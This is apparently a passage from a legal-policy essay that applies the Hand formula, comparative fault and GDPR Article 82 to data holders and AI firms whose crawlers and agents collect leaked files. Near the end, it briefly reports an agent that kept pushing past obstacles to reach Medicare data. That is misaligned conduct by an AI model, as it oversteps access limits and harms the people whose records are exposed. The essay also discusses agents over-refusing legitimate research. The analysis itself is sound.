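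Suppose the chance of collection within a year is 2%. The expected loss is 0.02 × $2,000,000 = $40,000, so scanning costs more than it saves, and the company isn't negligent if it doesn't scan. If AI crawlers and agents raise the chance to 30%, the expected loss becomes $600,000. Scanning would then save ten times what it costs, so the company should scan.

The company's practices have not changed, but they have become negligent because AI firms now collect more data. The company might reasonably complain about having to pay for the scan. The Hand formula leaves out who created a risk. Still, anyone weighing the benefits of large-scale crawling against its costs should include the $60,000 that each holder now has to spend.

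The company also has to count the whole $2 million, including harm to its customers. If it would lose only $100,000 itself, its expected loss at the higher probability is $30,000, so it will save money by not scanning. Liability to customers is meant to correct this.

### When both should take precautions

In the same example, an AI firm could build a filter for $10 million a year that would catch 60% of leaked files before anyone used them. Suppose that holders have done most of what they should and only 50 such files are still open. The expected harm that the filter prevents is

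50 × 0.30 × $2,000,000 × 0.60 = $18,000,000

so the filter is worth building even after nearly all the holders have done their part. It stops paying only if fewer than 28 files remain.

The holder also still has a reason to scan when the filter is in place. The filter reduces the expected loss from one open file from $600,000 to $240,000, which is still four times the cost of scanning. Each precaution catches files that the other misses, so one side's duty need not cancel the other's.

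The conclusion depends most on the filter catching 60% of the files that scanning has missed. In practice, both tools may look for the same things, such as card numbers and scanned passports. The files that remain after scanning would then be the ones that the filter is least likely to recognise:

| Share of the remaining 50 files that the filter catches | Expected harm prevented | Is it worth $10 million? |
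|---|---|---|
| 60% | $18 million | Yes |
| 33% | $9.9 million | Just short |
| 20% | $6 million | No |

If the filter caught more than 90% of leaked files, the expected loss from one open file would fall below $60,000, and scanning would no longer be worth its cost. This assumes that AI firms are the only threat, but criminals also search for open files.

The example also overstates the benefit of scanning, because it assumes that the company has an open file, when a real company doesn't know whether it has one. If the chance of having one were one in ten, the expected loss at the 30% chance of collection would be $60,000, and scanning would only break even. But a small company can scan a few storage buckets for much less than $60,000. Without good real-world figures, the formula is more useful for identifying what the two sides disagree about than for calculating an answer.

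### How courts divide a loss

Most American states use comparative fault, under which a jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame. In a hypothetical leak that causes $2 million in losses, a jury might find the data holder 70% at fault and the AI firm 30%.

If the holder suffered the loss and sued the firm, the result would depend on the state. In California, the holder would recover $600,000. In many other states, it would recover nothing because it was more than half to blame. In Virginia and a few other states, a claimant who was even slightly at fault normally recovers nothing.

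If the loss fell on customers who had done nothing wrong, they could collect the whole $2 million from either defendant in states with joint and several liability. That defendant would then have to pursue the other for its share. In states with several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the customers would lose $600,000 if they could not find out which firm had taken the file, a common problem with crawlers. A court might also dismiss their claims before dividing liability, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

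A data holder may also argue that the crawler, not the open server, caused the harm. A later event can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability if it was unexpected enough, in which case lawyers call it a superseding cause. The argument usually fails when the later event is exactly what the missing precaution should have prevented. For example, a company that should have used a password to keep strangers out can't escape liability by arguing that a stranger came in. AI crawlers and agents are now so common that few holders could call their arrival unexpected.

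An AI firm could try the same defence if a criminal got a leaked key from its chatbot and used it to steal money. The fact that the criminal acted deliberately would help the firm. But if the firm knew that its model could repeat working keys, it would struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen a theft.

### Is it the "same processing"?

In European law, Article 82 of the GDPR governs shared liability when several controllers or processors are involved in "the same processing" and are responsible for the damage it causes. Each is liable to the data subject for the entire damage (Article 82(4)), but one that has paid in full can claim back from the others the part they were responsible for (Article 82(5)). If someone won €100 from a data holder for losing control of their data, and the AI firm was 30% responsible, the holder could recover €30 from the firm.

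This rule probably does not apply to a careless holder and a firm that happened to collect its data. The most relevant decision is Fashion ID, a 2019 case about a German online clothes shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they didn't click it. The EU's highest court held that the shop could be jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting and transmitting the data. But the court said in its press release that the shop did not appear to be a controller of what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

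LexBlog explains that an organisation is a controller only of operations whose purposes and means it determines, not of earlier or later steps in the chain. Panopticon's *Fashionably late* (2019) quotes the court as adding that joint controllers may take part "at different stages" and "to different degrees", so they need not be equally liable.

A company with an open storage bucket decides to store customer records, and an AI firm decides to copy web pages and train a model on them. Neither chooses the other's purposes. Thomas Helbing's *Joint Controllers (Article 26 GDPR)* describes bodies that decide independently as separate controllers. On this view, the company is responsible for storing the records and the firm for training on them, so Article 82(4) would not make either liable for the other's part.

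The transfer is harder to classify, because the server discloses the file and the crawler collects it in a single exchange. Unlike the clothes shop, which chose to install Facebook's button, the holder of an open bucket probably doesn't know that the crawler exists. But Article 82(4) applies to controllers "involved in the same processing" and doesn't require them to have made decisions together. A court could therefore treat the exchange as one operation with two controllers. The CJEU does not seem to have decided the question.

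Whether the holder's and the AI firm's processing counts as the same may not matter much to a data subject who sues the holder, because the German ruling on Facebook allows a claim against the holder for loss of control even when the scrapers are unknown. Mogendorf and Schubert (2024), in *Federal Court Decision on Scraping Increases GDPR-related Litigation Risks*, say the ruling makes such claims much easier to bring. It could matter more to the holder. If the processing isn't the same, the holder can't use Article 82(5) to recover part of the money from the AI firm and would have to rely on national law. Someone who sued the AI firm alone would then also have to show what damage the firm's own processing had caused.

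### Should an agent take more care than a crawler?

In the Nova Scotia case, the teenager's program saved thousands of documents without anybody reading them, from a website full of documents that really were public. So EFF and CIPPIC could plausibly argue that nothing had signalled a mistake. But an AI agent that opened one of the private files to answer a question would read it, and could probably infer that a named person's government records weren't meant for strangers.

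Under the Hand formula, the agent should take more care because the precaution costs less. The firm is already paying for a model to read the document, so having it notice an obvious mistake adds very little to the cost. Tort law similarly requires people, in general, to use any special knowledge or skill they have. A doctor who sees someone choking can't defend a clumsy rescue by pointing out that most bystanders know no medicine.

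An agent that suspected a document had been left public by mistake could sometimes take care without refusing to read it. Even if it was unsure what the holder intended, it could stop opening neighbouring files, leave private details out of its answer, avoid keeping a copy and alert the firm so that someone could tell the holder.

Firms might object that this duty penalises those whose models are best at detecting exposed data and rewards those whose agents detect none. Courts could avoid that by asking what a reasonably designed agent would have detected, so that a firm could not escape the duty by switching detection off.

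False alarms are a bigger problem. Court judgments, obituaries and medical case reports all contain private details that somebody published on purpose. A journalist may be investigating the leak itself, and a patient may have asked the agent to fetch their own records. An agent that avoided every document with a name and a diagnosis would be useless for a lot of legitimate research, which is what open-web advocates fear. The agent could often solve the problem by asking its user, though this is slower and the user may lie.

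The firm may also argue that any duty belongs to the user, citing the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity, but the firm designed the agent and is in a better position than the user to make it careful. The ruling interpreted a hacking statute and set no general rule about care. A shopper using an assistant in their own browser can see which website it is on. But a commentary in JOLT Digest (2026) describes newer agents as proactive systems that solve problems on a user's behalf, and someone who asks such an agent for health statistics may never learn which files it opened.

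A model that recognises a mistake also has to act on it. The Medicare agent that Coker wrote about apparently kept trying after it met obstacles, which are a much clearer sign that it should stop than a private document in an odd place. A firm would therefore have to test both whether its agents can tell that they should stop and whether they do.

The difference between agents and crawlers may not last. A firm can also run a small model over the pages its crawler collects, and the main reason not to is the cost of checking billions of them. As that cost falls, the Hand formula will require more care from firms that run crawlers too.
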